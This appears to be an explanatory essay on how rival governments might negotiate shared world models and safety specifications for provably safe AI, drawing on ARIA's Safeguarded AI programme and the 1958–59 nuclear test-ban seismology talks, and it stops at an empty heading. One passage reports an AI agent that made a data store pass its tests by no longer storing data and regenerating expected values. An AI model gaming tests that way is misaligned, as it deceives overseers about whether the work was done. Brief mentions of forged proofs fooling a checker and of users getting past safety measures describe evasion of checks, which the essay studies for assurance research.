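# Negotiating Shared World Models and Safety Specifications Between Rival Governments

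## What a safety proof assumes and what rival governments would have to agree on

A mathematical proof that an AI system is safe rests on two documents. One is a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions may affect the world. The other is a safety specification, which defines, in the model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable. A proof valid for one pair of documents may fail for another. Governments that distrust each other have reason to be interested in such proofs, since anyone can check a proof without trusting its author. But two rivals would first have to agree on both documents, and no governments have yet negotiated such a pair.

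### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the approach its name. Its seventeen authors, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were reacting to the fact that developers usually establish safety by testing. Testers can miss things. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users got round its safety measures within a day. The paper argues that AI developers should have to show positive evidence that the risk is low, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already do.

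"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce this guarantee: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, the procedure that establishes whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The paper does not claim that this design is new and traces it to a problem-solving program from 1961. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme builds on the same ideas.

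One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. A laboratory sends a company a genetic sequence, and the company builds the molecule. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxic substances, and to accept sequences with beneficial uses. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each order, the system must show that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit.

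The paper's appendix gives the formal version. A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the system chooses its actions, given everything it has observed and done so far. A world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification $\psi$ gives every pair $(\pi, m)$ a value between 0 and 1. In the DNA case, that value could be the probability that the system approves at least one dangerous order among its next thousand. The verifier computes or estimates the value, and the system qualifies if the result lies in "some permissible set". In practice, the verifier will often produce an upper bound on the probability of harm, and the permissible set will be everything at or below a maximum tolerable probability, which the definition doesn't specify and somebody has to choose.

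The model returns a set of distributions so that it can handle two sorts of uncertainty. Under Bayesian uncertainty, a person gives each possibility a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. Under Knightian uncertainty, no single probability is defensible. For example, nobody can say how likely it is that a hostile buyer will split a dangerous sequence over several innocent-looking orders. Using a set of distributions, called a credal set, means the people building the model don't have to choose one, but the verifier must then show that the specification holds for every distribution in the set.

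### What a rival can check

In the strongest case, the verifier produces a proof certificate, a record of a proof that another party can check. A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. A checking program tests each line and rejects the proof if any line fails. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so the proof can come from a rival state or an AI system that nobody trusts. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that the checking program takes only a few hundred lines of code, which is short enough for a government's own programmers to write from scratch.

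In proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997, the user of a program sets a safety policy, the untrusted producer supplies a proof that the program obeys it, and the user checks the proof. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) adapts this scheme to AI agents, with certificates that can hide some of the data behind the proof, which would matter to a state unwilling to show a rival how its system works. In both schemes the policy comes from the user's side, but two governments that certify systems to each other are both users, and each has its own idea of what the policy should be.

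The checker itself can be faulty. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean, the proof assistant behind much recent machine-checked mathematics, has a small trusted core and lets users export proofs for others to check. But Lean's July release notes (Lean, 2026) describe a flaw that let a malicious program make the core accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. An independent checker called nanoda had a different flaw, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the one in Lean, showed that a single forged proof could exploit both. A later Lean release fixed further flaws, some of which also affected exported proofs unless the user ran an outside checker too. This is a fairly tractable engineering problem, and the sensible response is for each rival government to write its own checker, keep it small and accept a certificate only when all the checkers agree.

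A missing certificate is weaker evidence that a system is unsafe than a valid certificate is that it is safe. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal verifier can certify every safe case. A treaty that required certificates would therefore exclude some safe systems, and a party whose system failed certification could plausibly claim that it was one of them.

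### What the check leaves open

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, list four conditions that a safety proof depends on but does not establish. The verifier must be sound, so that it accepts only real proofs. The mathematical theory behind the proof must be consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. The definitions must capture what people mean by safety. And the model must match the deployed system. Rivals can share the theory, as mathematicians everywhere already do, and cross-check the verifier, but they would have to negotiate the definitions and the model.

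In the DNA example, either the world model or the specification can be wrong while the proof stays valid. If the modelers did not know that a certain sequence codes for a toxin, the system can approve it and the certificate will still pass every check. The system may also approve a blight that attacks wheat if the specification's drafters considered only human health.

Errors of this kind are easy to make even in pure mathematics, which doesn't require a model of the outside world. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because the theorem is about positive numbers and Lean counts zero among the natural numbers. That error would come to light because a sound checker cannot accept a proof of a false statement. An error that makes the statement weaker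 than intended is worse, because the proof still goes through. The problem grows with the length of the statement. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean took more than 10,000 lines of code on top of the standard library, and a definition of "dangerous sequence" that two governments could both sign would probably be at least as long.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two weak points in ordinary software. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down, and the model gap is the difference between the assumed environment and the real one. In one case, an AI agent was assigned to speed up a data store. The new version ran six times faster and passed every correctness test because it no longer stored the data and instead regenerated the test's predictable values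 on demand. No one had written down the requirement that the store keep its data. The paper argues that in an open, changing world, people can keep narrowing both gaps but can't certify that either is closed.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) criticizes *Guaranteed Safe AI* because a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the whole class of models under consideration is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues would probably not dispute this, since their guarantee is explicitly relative to the world model, and they recommend monitoring a system in use for signs that the model is inaccurate. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the most useful feature of the approach for a negotiation, because diplomats can argue over written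 assumptions, though it gives them no reason to expect agreement.

### Levels of model and specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of making each document by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The two scales are separate, so Level 3 on one does not correspond to Level 3 on the other.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and code | None |
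| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Judgements by a pool of people, from intuition |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against specific human-made models | Natural-language text that a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps machine-made, with a full audit by human experts | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Formal logic at the top, with neural networks standing for some human concepts |
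| 5 | None needed; the specification holds in all possible worlds | AI-written parts, each with a human audit |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | – | A complete encoding of everything humans might want |

Level 3 for world models and Level 5 for specifications explicitly include human audit. Specification Levels 1, 3 and 6 also rely on people as judges or authors, and a Level 2 world model has to assign enough credence to models that scientists have already built. The phrase "human domain experts" is reasonable within one country, but between two rivals it leaves open whose experts are meant.

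Governments cannot settle questions about DNA screening by moving to Level 4 and relying on physics, even though none of them disputes its laws. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics. Somebody has to gather and interpret those facts.

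### How one error rate decides the result

The paper uses a small calculation to show why a dispute over a world model matters. Suppose a verifier has proved that a screening system will approve no dangerous order, relative to a given world model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability that the model is wrong about the next order, given that it has been right so far. Then the model is right about the first order with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and about all of the first $n$ orders with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The proof applies while the model is right, so the guarantee holds in the real world for all $n$ orders with at least the same probability.

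Now let two governments look at the same system over 1,000 orders. The first thinks the model errs at most once in 10,000 orders:

$$(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.905$$

The second thinks it may err once in 1,000:

$$(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.368$$

So the first government has a guarantee good to about 90 percent, and the second has one good to about 37 percent. They have checked the same certificate and neither has found a fault in it. If each writes its error rate into the world model, as the authors recommend doing with model uncertainty, the bound comes to about 10 percent for one and 63 percent for the other. Under a limit of, say, 20 percent, the system passes in one capital and fails in the other. (A guarantee of 99 percent over the same 1,000 orders would need an error rate of about one in 100,000.)

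They could in principle settle $\varepsilon$ by experiment. To support one in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, they would need about 30,000 test orders whose true danger somebody already knew, and the model would have to get every one right. The test orders would also have to resemble the real ones. Kang and Kim point out that in security an adversary tests the match between model and reality on the deployed system. An adversary will look for the orders that the test set left out.

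Another way to ease the problem is to approve a system for a limited time and verify it again before renewal, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Over 100 orders, even the pessimistic government's estimate rises back to about 90 percent. But over ten such periods it falls to 37 percent again, so shorter approvals help only if the governments can agree at each renewal on how to correct the model using experience from the last period.

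### How far proofs reach in 2026

Proofs are becoming easier to produce, but the world models and specifications they depend on are still hard to write. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even simple software properties required a very large amount of specialised labour. AI has since taken over much of that labour. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the size of the result. Code is a favourable case because the processor's designers have already written down most of the world model. For unfamiliar environments, the system in *Algebraic World Model* (2026) learns rules by interaction and then proves in Lean what is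 reachable or impossible under them, though only further interaction can test whether the rules fit the environment. For specifications, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that automatic translation from ordinary language into formal rules usually gets the grammar right but often gets the meaning wrong. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a review of AI safety research, concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most capable AI systems.

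### What the proposal leaves to governments

Dalrymple and colleagues have international agreement in mind. They write that certificates can show conformity with "auditable-to-all-parties specifications" in a way that "requires minimal trust among said parties". They compare this with nuclear treaties, several of which, they say, were ratified largely because each side could verify that the other was not using its nuclear activities for military purposes.

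The comparison supports the part about certificates but is less helpful for the documents, because parties can verify compliance only after they agree on what counts as a violation and which measurements will show one. Making a specification auditable does not ensure agreement either, since a government that can read every line is well placed to object to it.

The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the specification to set the acceptable level of risk by encoding "societal risk criteria", which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". The paper does not explain who belongs to the collective or how it reaches a decision. Its discussion of oversight describes a developer who lists its assumptions and a regulator who challenges them and can refuse a licence. No regulator has that authority over two governments. *Singapore Consensus 2026* calls disagreement over how AI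 should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and offers voting as one procedure that people accept, but a state that believes its security is at stake will seldom agree to be outvoted. Dalrymple and colleagues leave these questions out deliberately, stating early on that they will concentrate on the technical side and referring readers elsewhere for the politics.

Two of their observations make the political task look smaller. Once satisfactory specifications exist, verifying each new system against them should take much less work, so one hard negotiation could cover many systems. The parties could also start with something narrow, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make any pathogen on a list. They would then have to agree on the list, but not on the meaning of harm.

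Rival governments would have to answer five questions about the documents, whether narrow or broad. The same questions apply to earlier cases where hostile states had to share a scientific model, a risk limit or a technical standard.

- Who writes the model? The side with the better laboratories will know more about dangerous sequences, and the other side will wonder what it left out.
- Who validates it, and with whose data? In the calculation above, everything turned on an error rate that neither government could read off the certificate.
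- Who sets the limit? The mathematics works equally well with 20 percent or one in a million.
- Who may revise the documents? Biologists will discover new toxins, and a proof relative to the old model is not a proof relative to the new one, so each revision reopens every certificate already issued. Krentsel and colleagues leave revision to the people with authority to judge a system's behaviour, and between rivals there are two sets of those.
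- What happens when the parties disagree? They might keep the old version in force, let each side apply its own, hand the dispute to a third party or walk away, and each of these favours somebody.

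## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and its hope for international agreement

The most concrete attempt so far to build world models and specifications that many parties could share is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Parliament created ARIA as a public body to fund ambitious research. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI". He began with a theory of how the work might bring rival powers to cooperate, but the programme had largely abandoned it by 2026.

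### A library of models and a gatekeeper

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, proposes a library of world models and specifications under version control, the method programmers use to record every change to shared code. AI systems would draft changes to the models from scientific papers, data and conversations with "trusted expert user groups", and would draft changes to the specifications from collective deliberation. People would audit each change before it entered the library. Every later guarantee would depend on the audited models, which Dalrymple called a "root of trust", and therefore on the auditors.

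A "gatekeeper" then admits only AI systems with a valid certificate, which must show that the probability of harm stays below a limit under every starting condition the model allows. Dalrymple was willing to let strongly superhuman AI search for the proofs, but he limited the AI that drafts the models to roughly human level because no proof checker would catch a false model.

Under his two-line sample specification, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that an AI controller harms anyone who would have been fine if it had done nothing. Rivals could dispute several things in it. It allows an AI to stand by while a disaster unfolds, it makes no distinction between injuring one person and injuring a million, and it does not define which people it covers.

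Dalrymple wanted the first demonstrations to be in fields such as electricity grids and clinical trials. One of his criteria, in a revised edition of *Safeguarded AI* (2024), was that the main difficulty should not be a lack of scientific consensus. That is sensible at first, but such demonstrations would reveal little about how well the library works when experts disagree.

### How the programme hoped to move governments

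Dalrymple models cooperation as a game between two players, whom we can take to be rival governments. Each chooses either unconstrained AI or safeguarded AI, which means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. An accident is worth 0 to both players. Winning the race with unconstrained AI, without an accident, is worth 1.

Two variables drive the result. The first, $T$, is the number of years of research needed before safeguarded AI can end the period of acute risk, for instance by defending against rogue AI systems. The second, $\alpha_0$, is the economic value of safeguarded AI during those years, as a share of what unconstrained AI would earn. After $T$ years the restriction ends and the share rises to 100 percent. Dalrymple discounts the future at 5.33 percent a year, the American federal funds rate at the time, so the share of value that a government keeps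 over the whole future is

$$\alpha = \alpha_0(1-\gamma^T) + \gamma^T, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{1.0533}$$

With 10 years and 16.9 percent, $\alpha$ comes to about 66 percent.

The remaining numbers are fixed. Unconstrained AI causes an accident with probability 50 percent and safeguarded AI with probability 0.6 percent. A government that holds back while its rival does not has a 5 percent chance of winning the race. If it loses to an unconstrained rival it keeps 10 percent of the value, but if it loses to a safeguarded one it keeps at least 99 percent. These assumptions give each government the following payoffs:

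| | Rival chooses safeguarded | Rival chooses unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Government chooses safeguarded | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Government chooses unconstrained | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51, for example, is mostly a 95 percent chance of winning multiplied by a 50 percent chance of surviving the victory.

This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Each government does best by matching its rival, holding back if the rival holds back (0.66 against 0.51 for racing) and racing if the rival races (0.28 against 0.08 for holding back). Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 57 percent likely to do the same.

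At lower values of $\alpha$ the game changes. Below about 51 percent it becomes a prisoner's dilemma: both governments would prefer mutual restraint, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Below about 28 percent they are in deadlock, where even mutual restraint is worse for both than a race. The thesis places three points on this map:

| | Years of research | Value in the meantime | $\alpha$ | Region |
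|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% | Deadlock |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% | Stag hunt |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 17% | 66% | Stag hunt |

The programme hoped to move governments from the first row to the second by demonstrating that the method works and pays. Time does most of the work here. At 13 years or less, the game is a stag hunt even if safeguarded AI earns nothing in the meantime. (The thesis's text gives slightly looser targets, under 15 years and over 5 percent. A programme that only just met both would land in the prisoner's dilemma.)

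### What the players already agree on

The game is symmetric, so every number in it is the same for both governments. Three of the fixed numbers depend on the governments' world models and specifications, which are not variables.

Dalrymple assumes a 50 percent chance of an accident with unconstrained AI. He defends this as the "minimally confident" choice, so the figure reflects ignorance rather than measurement. With his other numbers unchanged, the game is a stag hunt only if the chance is above about 34 percent, so a government that puts the risk at 20 percent will race. Dalrymple tests other values, but he changes them for both players at once.

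The 0.6 percent for safeguarded AI would come from a safety proof, which depends on a world model. If one government distrusts the model and puts the true figure at 30 percent, it is back in the prisoner's dilemma, as it would be at anything above about 24 percent. Above about 58 percent, it is in deadlock. Cooperation then fails even if the other government trusts the model completely, because once that government expects its rival to race, it does better by racing too.

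The 99 percent figure is in effect an assumption about the specification. Dalrymple justifies it by arguing that a safeguarded design "would be multilateralist" by definition, so it hardly matters whose system comes first. A government that expected its rival's specification to favor that rival would choose a lower number, and below about 49 percent the game is no longer a stag hunt.

The game describes two governments that have already negotiated both documents and only have to decide whether to act on them. It models that decision reasonably well, but it leaves out the negotiation, which is the hardest part of reaching an agreement between rivals.

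### The countries on the list

The revised thesis added a section on international collaboration, in which Dalrymple hoped to avoid "undue incentives to race ahead at the expense of safety". The section proposed joint workshops, research visits, working groups and information-sharing arrangements, "particularly with interested ATAS-exempt countries".

The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) requires many foreign researchers to get security clearance before they work on sensitive subjects in Britain, including mathematics and artificial intelligence. It is meant to keep knowledge out of foreign weapons programmes. *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* exempts nationals of 38 countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and most of Europe. Chinese, Russian and Indian nationals are not exempt.

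Dalrymple wanted the programme's modelling language, library software and checker to be open source, because he saw them as the platform for a "global assurance mechanism" through which different actors could verify that each other's AI systems comply with "internationally agreed norms". A Chinese laboratory could therefore download the tools, but its scientists would probably not be in the working groups that discussed how to use them, and the machine-learning work was to take place in secret at a single British institution. Access to the finished software is a poor substitute for a part in writing it if a government is worried about what a rival has left out of a model. Dalrymple warned in a footnote that even a fully transparent model has free parameters, which can encode bias "in hard-to-notice ways".

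### Deliberation and bargaining

The programme did recognise that somebody has to choose the specifications. In October 2024, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million for up to 18 months of work by economists, lawyers, philosophers and political scientists. ARIA asked for ways for representative groups to deliberate about specifications and acceptable risks, "quantitative bargaining solutions" for cases where stakeholders' goals and risk tolerances are irreconcilable, and ways to elicit societal risk curves. These curves, familiar from nuclear safety, plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill, so a society can specify that it tolerates small accidents more often than large ones. The sample specification above has a single threshold, so it cannot set different limits for small and large accidents.

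The call had ordinary stakeholders in mind more than states. Geopolitics came up once, at the end of a list of existing structures that applicants might consider. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the funded teams names six projects:

- The Institute for Law & AI: AI systems that follow the law.
- The Meaning Alignment Institute: better formal models of society.
- The Centre for Future Generations: governance of organisations that do advanced AI research.
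- The University of Birmingham and the CISPA Helmholtz Center: safety verification that preserves privacy.
- A team under Markus Brill at the University of Warwick: social choice methods for combining people's safety preferences.
- The AI & Democracy Foundation: deliberation about AI specifications.

None of the titles mentions negotiation between governments. The Birmingham project is probably the most useful to rivals with systems to hide.

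Some of the published work is closely related to this problem. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), including Brill and other members of the team, study which options a society should accept when a minority strongly objects. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), which ARIA also supported, studies the stricter standard of unanimity. That standard is closer to what rival governments would need, since either can walk away.

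### The change of course

In November 2025 ARIA abandoned the machine-learning part of the programme shortly before applications closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, attributes the decision to the speed of AI progress. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that many of the abilities the programme had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway, and that the money would be better spent on the modelling and proof tools.

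ARIA next changed its applications work, dropping the planned demonstrations on physical systems and turning to cybersecurity, where it is now funding eight projects with £22 million. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. Open availability is also a problem for the game model, although ARIA doesn't draw the connection, because a pact between two players does little about a third party who can download a dangerous system.

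Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. In the second *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. One is the pace of progress, which led ARIA to move £18 million from machine learning to tools. The other is that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", so the programme will work on societal resilience instead. Ammann refers readers to ARIA's earlier note on the changes, but that note mentions only the first reason.

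One possible explanation, suggested by the word "timely", is that the game doesn't model how long the race takes. Both governments can spend ten years on research, and the only question is whether the results justify the wait. If unconstrained AI can decide the race in three years, a method that takes ten will arrive too late, even if it looks attractive on the map.

In this programme, resilience means using AI to develop the software, hardware and control systems that a society depends on, and to prove them correct. Britain can verify its own firewalls against its own specification without a treaty or another government's approval. Resilience is therefore a more realistic goal for a programme that ends in 2027, but it leaves the problem of agreeing on shared world models and safety specifications roughly where it was in 2024.

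The second thesis is nevertheless clearer about where that problem lies. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people need to audit these most carefully. She adds that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". Her examples are a regulator who accepts a company's safety case and an engineering team that builds on another's component. In both cases, the parties usually share a legal system they can turn to in a dispute.

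Under her plans for the library, contributors would be able to split it into branches, develop them separately and merge them later. When two branches conflict, the software would identify the exact constraint that the merger violates. Two governments working on an AI safety proof could use this directly. Each could keep its own branch of the world model, and their negotiators would have a list of the points on which the two differ. ARIA's way of deciding what goes into the official version would not work for them, because a programme can appoint its own auditors, while rival governments would first have to agree on who the auditors are.

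## Joint seismology for a nuclear test ban, from the 1958 Geneva experts to today's monitoring network

Rival governments have written a scientific model together before. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests, and after seven weeks they agreed on a joint report. It contained most of a world model, describing the seismic waves from an underground explosion, how many earthquakes produce similar waves, and how many instruments it would take to tell the two apart. Less than five months later, the scientists who had agreed on the report were divided over new data.

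### The Conference of Experts

The two sides came with different ideas of what the meeting was for. President Eisenhower had written to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that the Soviets took this to mean a treaty was coming and the experts would fill in the details, while the Americans thought the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

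The West sent a single team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent their own delegation. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* nevertheless describes the meeting as in effect one between the Soviet Union and the West. The American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, announced that his experts had "complete authority" and would need no political guidance. But *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, by the historian Kai-Henrik Barth (1998), points out that politics had already shaped the choice of experts. The Americans sent one opponent of a test ban, one moderate supporter and a neutral chairman, the physicist James Fisk. The State Department sent only three fairly junior observers, while the Soviet delegation, led by the geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov, included a very senior diplomat,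 Semyon Tsarapkin.

The experts had little trouble with tests in the air or the sea. A deep underground test was harder, because seismic waves were the only sign of it, and they had data from just one. This was Rainier, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons in September 1957. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.)

The experts relied on a single criterion to tell explosions from earthquakes, the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the ground at some stations should first move down. The Western experts noticed that anyone who switched a few wires in a seismometer could make upward motion look like downward motion, so they would not rely on stations run by the country under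 suspicion.

The experts then bargained over the size of the network. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought existing seismic stations could deal with underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events as small as one kiloton would take about 650 stations, which Fedorov called unacceptable. Sir William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of ten ships and 160 to 170 land posts, each post with about ten seismometers. This network would identify 90 percent of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more, and the conference recommended a system based on it.

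The remaining 10 percent would look suspicious. The Soviets expected about 20 such events a year and the Americans about 100. The West wanted an on-site inspection after every unidentified event, while the Soviets wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

Even so, the report concluded that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. Both governments asked the UN Secretary-General to pass the report to the Security Council, according to the cover note of the United Nations' *Rapport de la Conférence d'experts* (1958). Eisenhower thought the conclusion was more important because Soviet experts had agreed with it, and he offered to negotiate a treaty based on the report.

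### The first revision

The diplomats met on 31 October 1958. That month the United States had finished Hardtack II, a test series that included several underground explosions. On 5 January 1959 the chief American delegate told Tsarapkin that the new data showed that the Geneva estimates were too optimistic.

The problem began when American seismologists lowered their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06, because they now thought that seven of the best stations had given unusually large readings. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so if an explosion of a given size produces a weaker signal than people thought, many more earthquakes resemble it. The Americans also decided that the first motion had to be three times as strong as the background noise to be readable, instead of twice.

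On these figures, the recommended network would identify 90 percent of seismic events only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year were indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, compared with an earlier estimate of 20 to 100.

For months the Soviets refused to consider the new data, arguing that the American seismometers did not match the 1958 specification. They gave way in November 1959 and sent experts to a second round of technical talks, Technical Working Group II. By now the two sides' instructions openly conflicted. Barth reports that the American scientists were to update the detection estimates using the new data, while the Soviet agenda excluded renegotiating them. Fedorov treated the 1958 report as binding and told the Americans that, unlike the Bible, it was not open to many interpretations.

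The two delegations fitted different formulas to the same explosions. With $M$ for seismic magnitude and $Y$ for yield in kilotons, they were

$$M_{\text{US}} = 3.65 + \log_{10} Y, \qquad M_{\text{USSR}} = 4.2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} Y$$

The formulas differ by only about 0.1 magnitude units at 20 kilotons, but by 0.55 at one kiloton, the range that worried people. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each step down the magnitude scale, so a gap of 0.55 multiplies the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions by about 3.5. The 1958 experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now estimated 25,000 and the Soviets 7,400, about the ratio that the difference between the formulas would predict. The Soviets then cut their figure to 3,000 in their final report.

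Much of the disagreement was about which readings to use. Seismic waves are weak at distances of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres, because a layer of the upper mantle spreads them out. The Soviets left out readings from this "shadow zone", and the Americans kept them. With this and other exclusions, the Soviets calculated a mean magnitude of 5.1 for Blanca, the largest Hardtack explosion, while the Americans calculated 4.8. The Soviets had a reasonable physical argument for excluding the shadow zone, but they also left out the smaller explosions. The American statistician John Tukey told them that other statisticians would look "in a very peculiar way" at anyone who worked like this.

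The best case for the Soviet position is that the report was the only thing the two sides had agreed on. The United States had collected the new data alone, using its own instruments and bombs, and many people in Washington wanted the talks to fail. If one party can reopen a joint model whenever its own tests produce different results, the other has little reason to sign. The Americans argued more simply that the 1958 figures rested on one small explosion, and that a government can't base its security on numbers it believes to be wrong.

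Both delegations seem to have argued in good faith. Barth found no evidence in the verbatim records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and found no instruction to the Americans to stress disagreement. Yet every scientist's position matched his nationality. For example, no Soviet expert defended the American seismometer and no American criticised it.

The talks ended in December 1959 without a joint statement. The scientists submitted an account of the proceedings with four annexes. One listed agreed technical improvements, and the other three gave the separate views of the Soviet, British and American delegations.

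Later measurements showed that both sides had made errors. The formula that seismologists accepted for Nevada by 1981 gives a one-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two formulas of 1959. (The same explosion at the main Soviet test site produces a stronger signal, which later caused a separate dispute.) The Americans were much further off on the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions. Romney had estimated 100 to 500 a year in the Soviet Union and China, but by the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales write, the true figure had turned out to be approximately zero. The Soviet optimism about monitoring was therefore closer to the truth, but the Soviets had defended it by keeping new evidence out, which would also have excluded the later evidence in their favor.

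### Decoupling

The other dispute of 1959 concerned cheating. Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a test ban, complained that the Geneva experts had ignored deliberate evasion, and wrote that in a contest with the police "the bootlegger has a great advantage". At his suggestion, physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how a country might hide a nuclear test.

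Their idea, called decoupling, was to weaken a bomb's seismic waves by exploding it in the middle of a large cavity. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong waves, but in a cavity the pressure on the walls may be low enough that the rock only flexes and springs back. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that this could make the waves up to 300 times weaker. A 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, could then look like a one-kiloton explosion on a seismograph.

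The Soviet experts were outraged and asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would invent ways around it. One of them argued that a cavity would make no difference, and another that it might strengthen the signal. Their suspicion of Latter was understandable, since he had co-written a book with Teller against a test ban. But Hans Bethe, who presented the theory with him, was one of the most prominent American supporters of a ban. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviets eventually accepted that the theory was valid but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice.

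Muffling a test in a cavity does work, though less well than Latter calculated. An American panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner estimated in 1959 that a cheater could probably reduce the apparent yield about tenfold. Chemical explosions in cavities the following year supported the theory, but with a factor below 300. A 2012 report by the US National Academies, cited by Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, gives the best result on record as a factor of 70, in salt, and puts the factor for harder rock at 20 to 40. Building a large enough cavity is also difficult. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that hiding one kiloton takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius. If the volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, Latter's 300 kilotons would need one more than 250 metres across.

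Decoupling did lasting damage to confidence in detection because the Geneva experts, who had asked how small an explosion the network could identify, now had to ask how large an explosion a determined cheater could hide. The answer depended on guesses about the rival's mining skills and nerve. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, found that networks could identify explosions below one kiloton if nobody tried to conceal them. The need to defeat every credible attempt at evasion kept the usable threshold higher.

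In February 1960 the United States proposed a ban on underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, and in March the Soviets accepted the number. Because the limit was a seismometer reading, the two sides could accept it without agreeing on how many kilotons it represented. The Americans estimated about 20, and the later figure for Nevada was about 10. The two sides still could not agree on inspections or on what to do about smaller tests. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

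### Shared data and national verdicts

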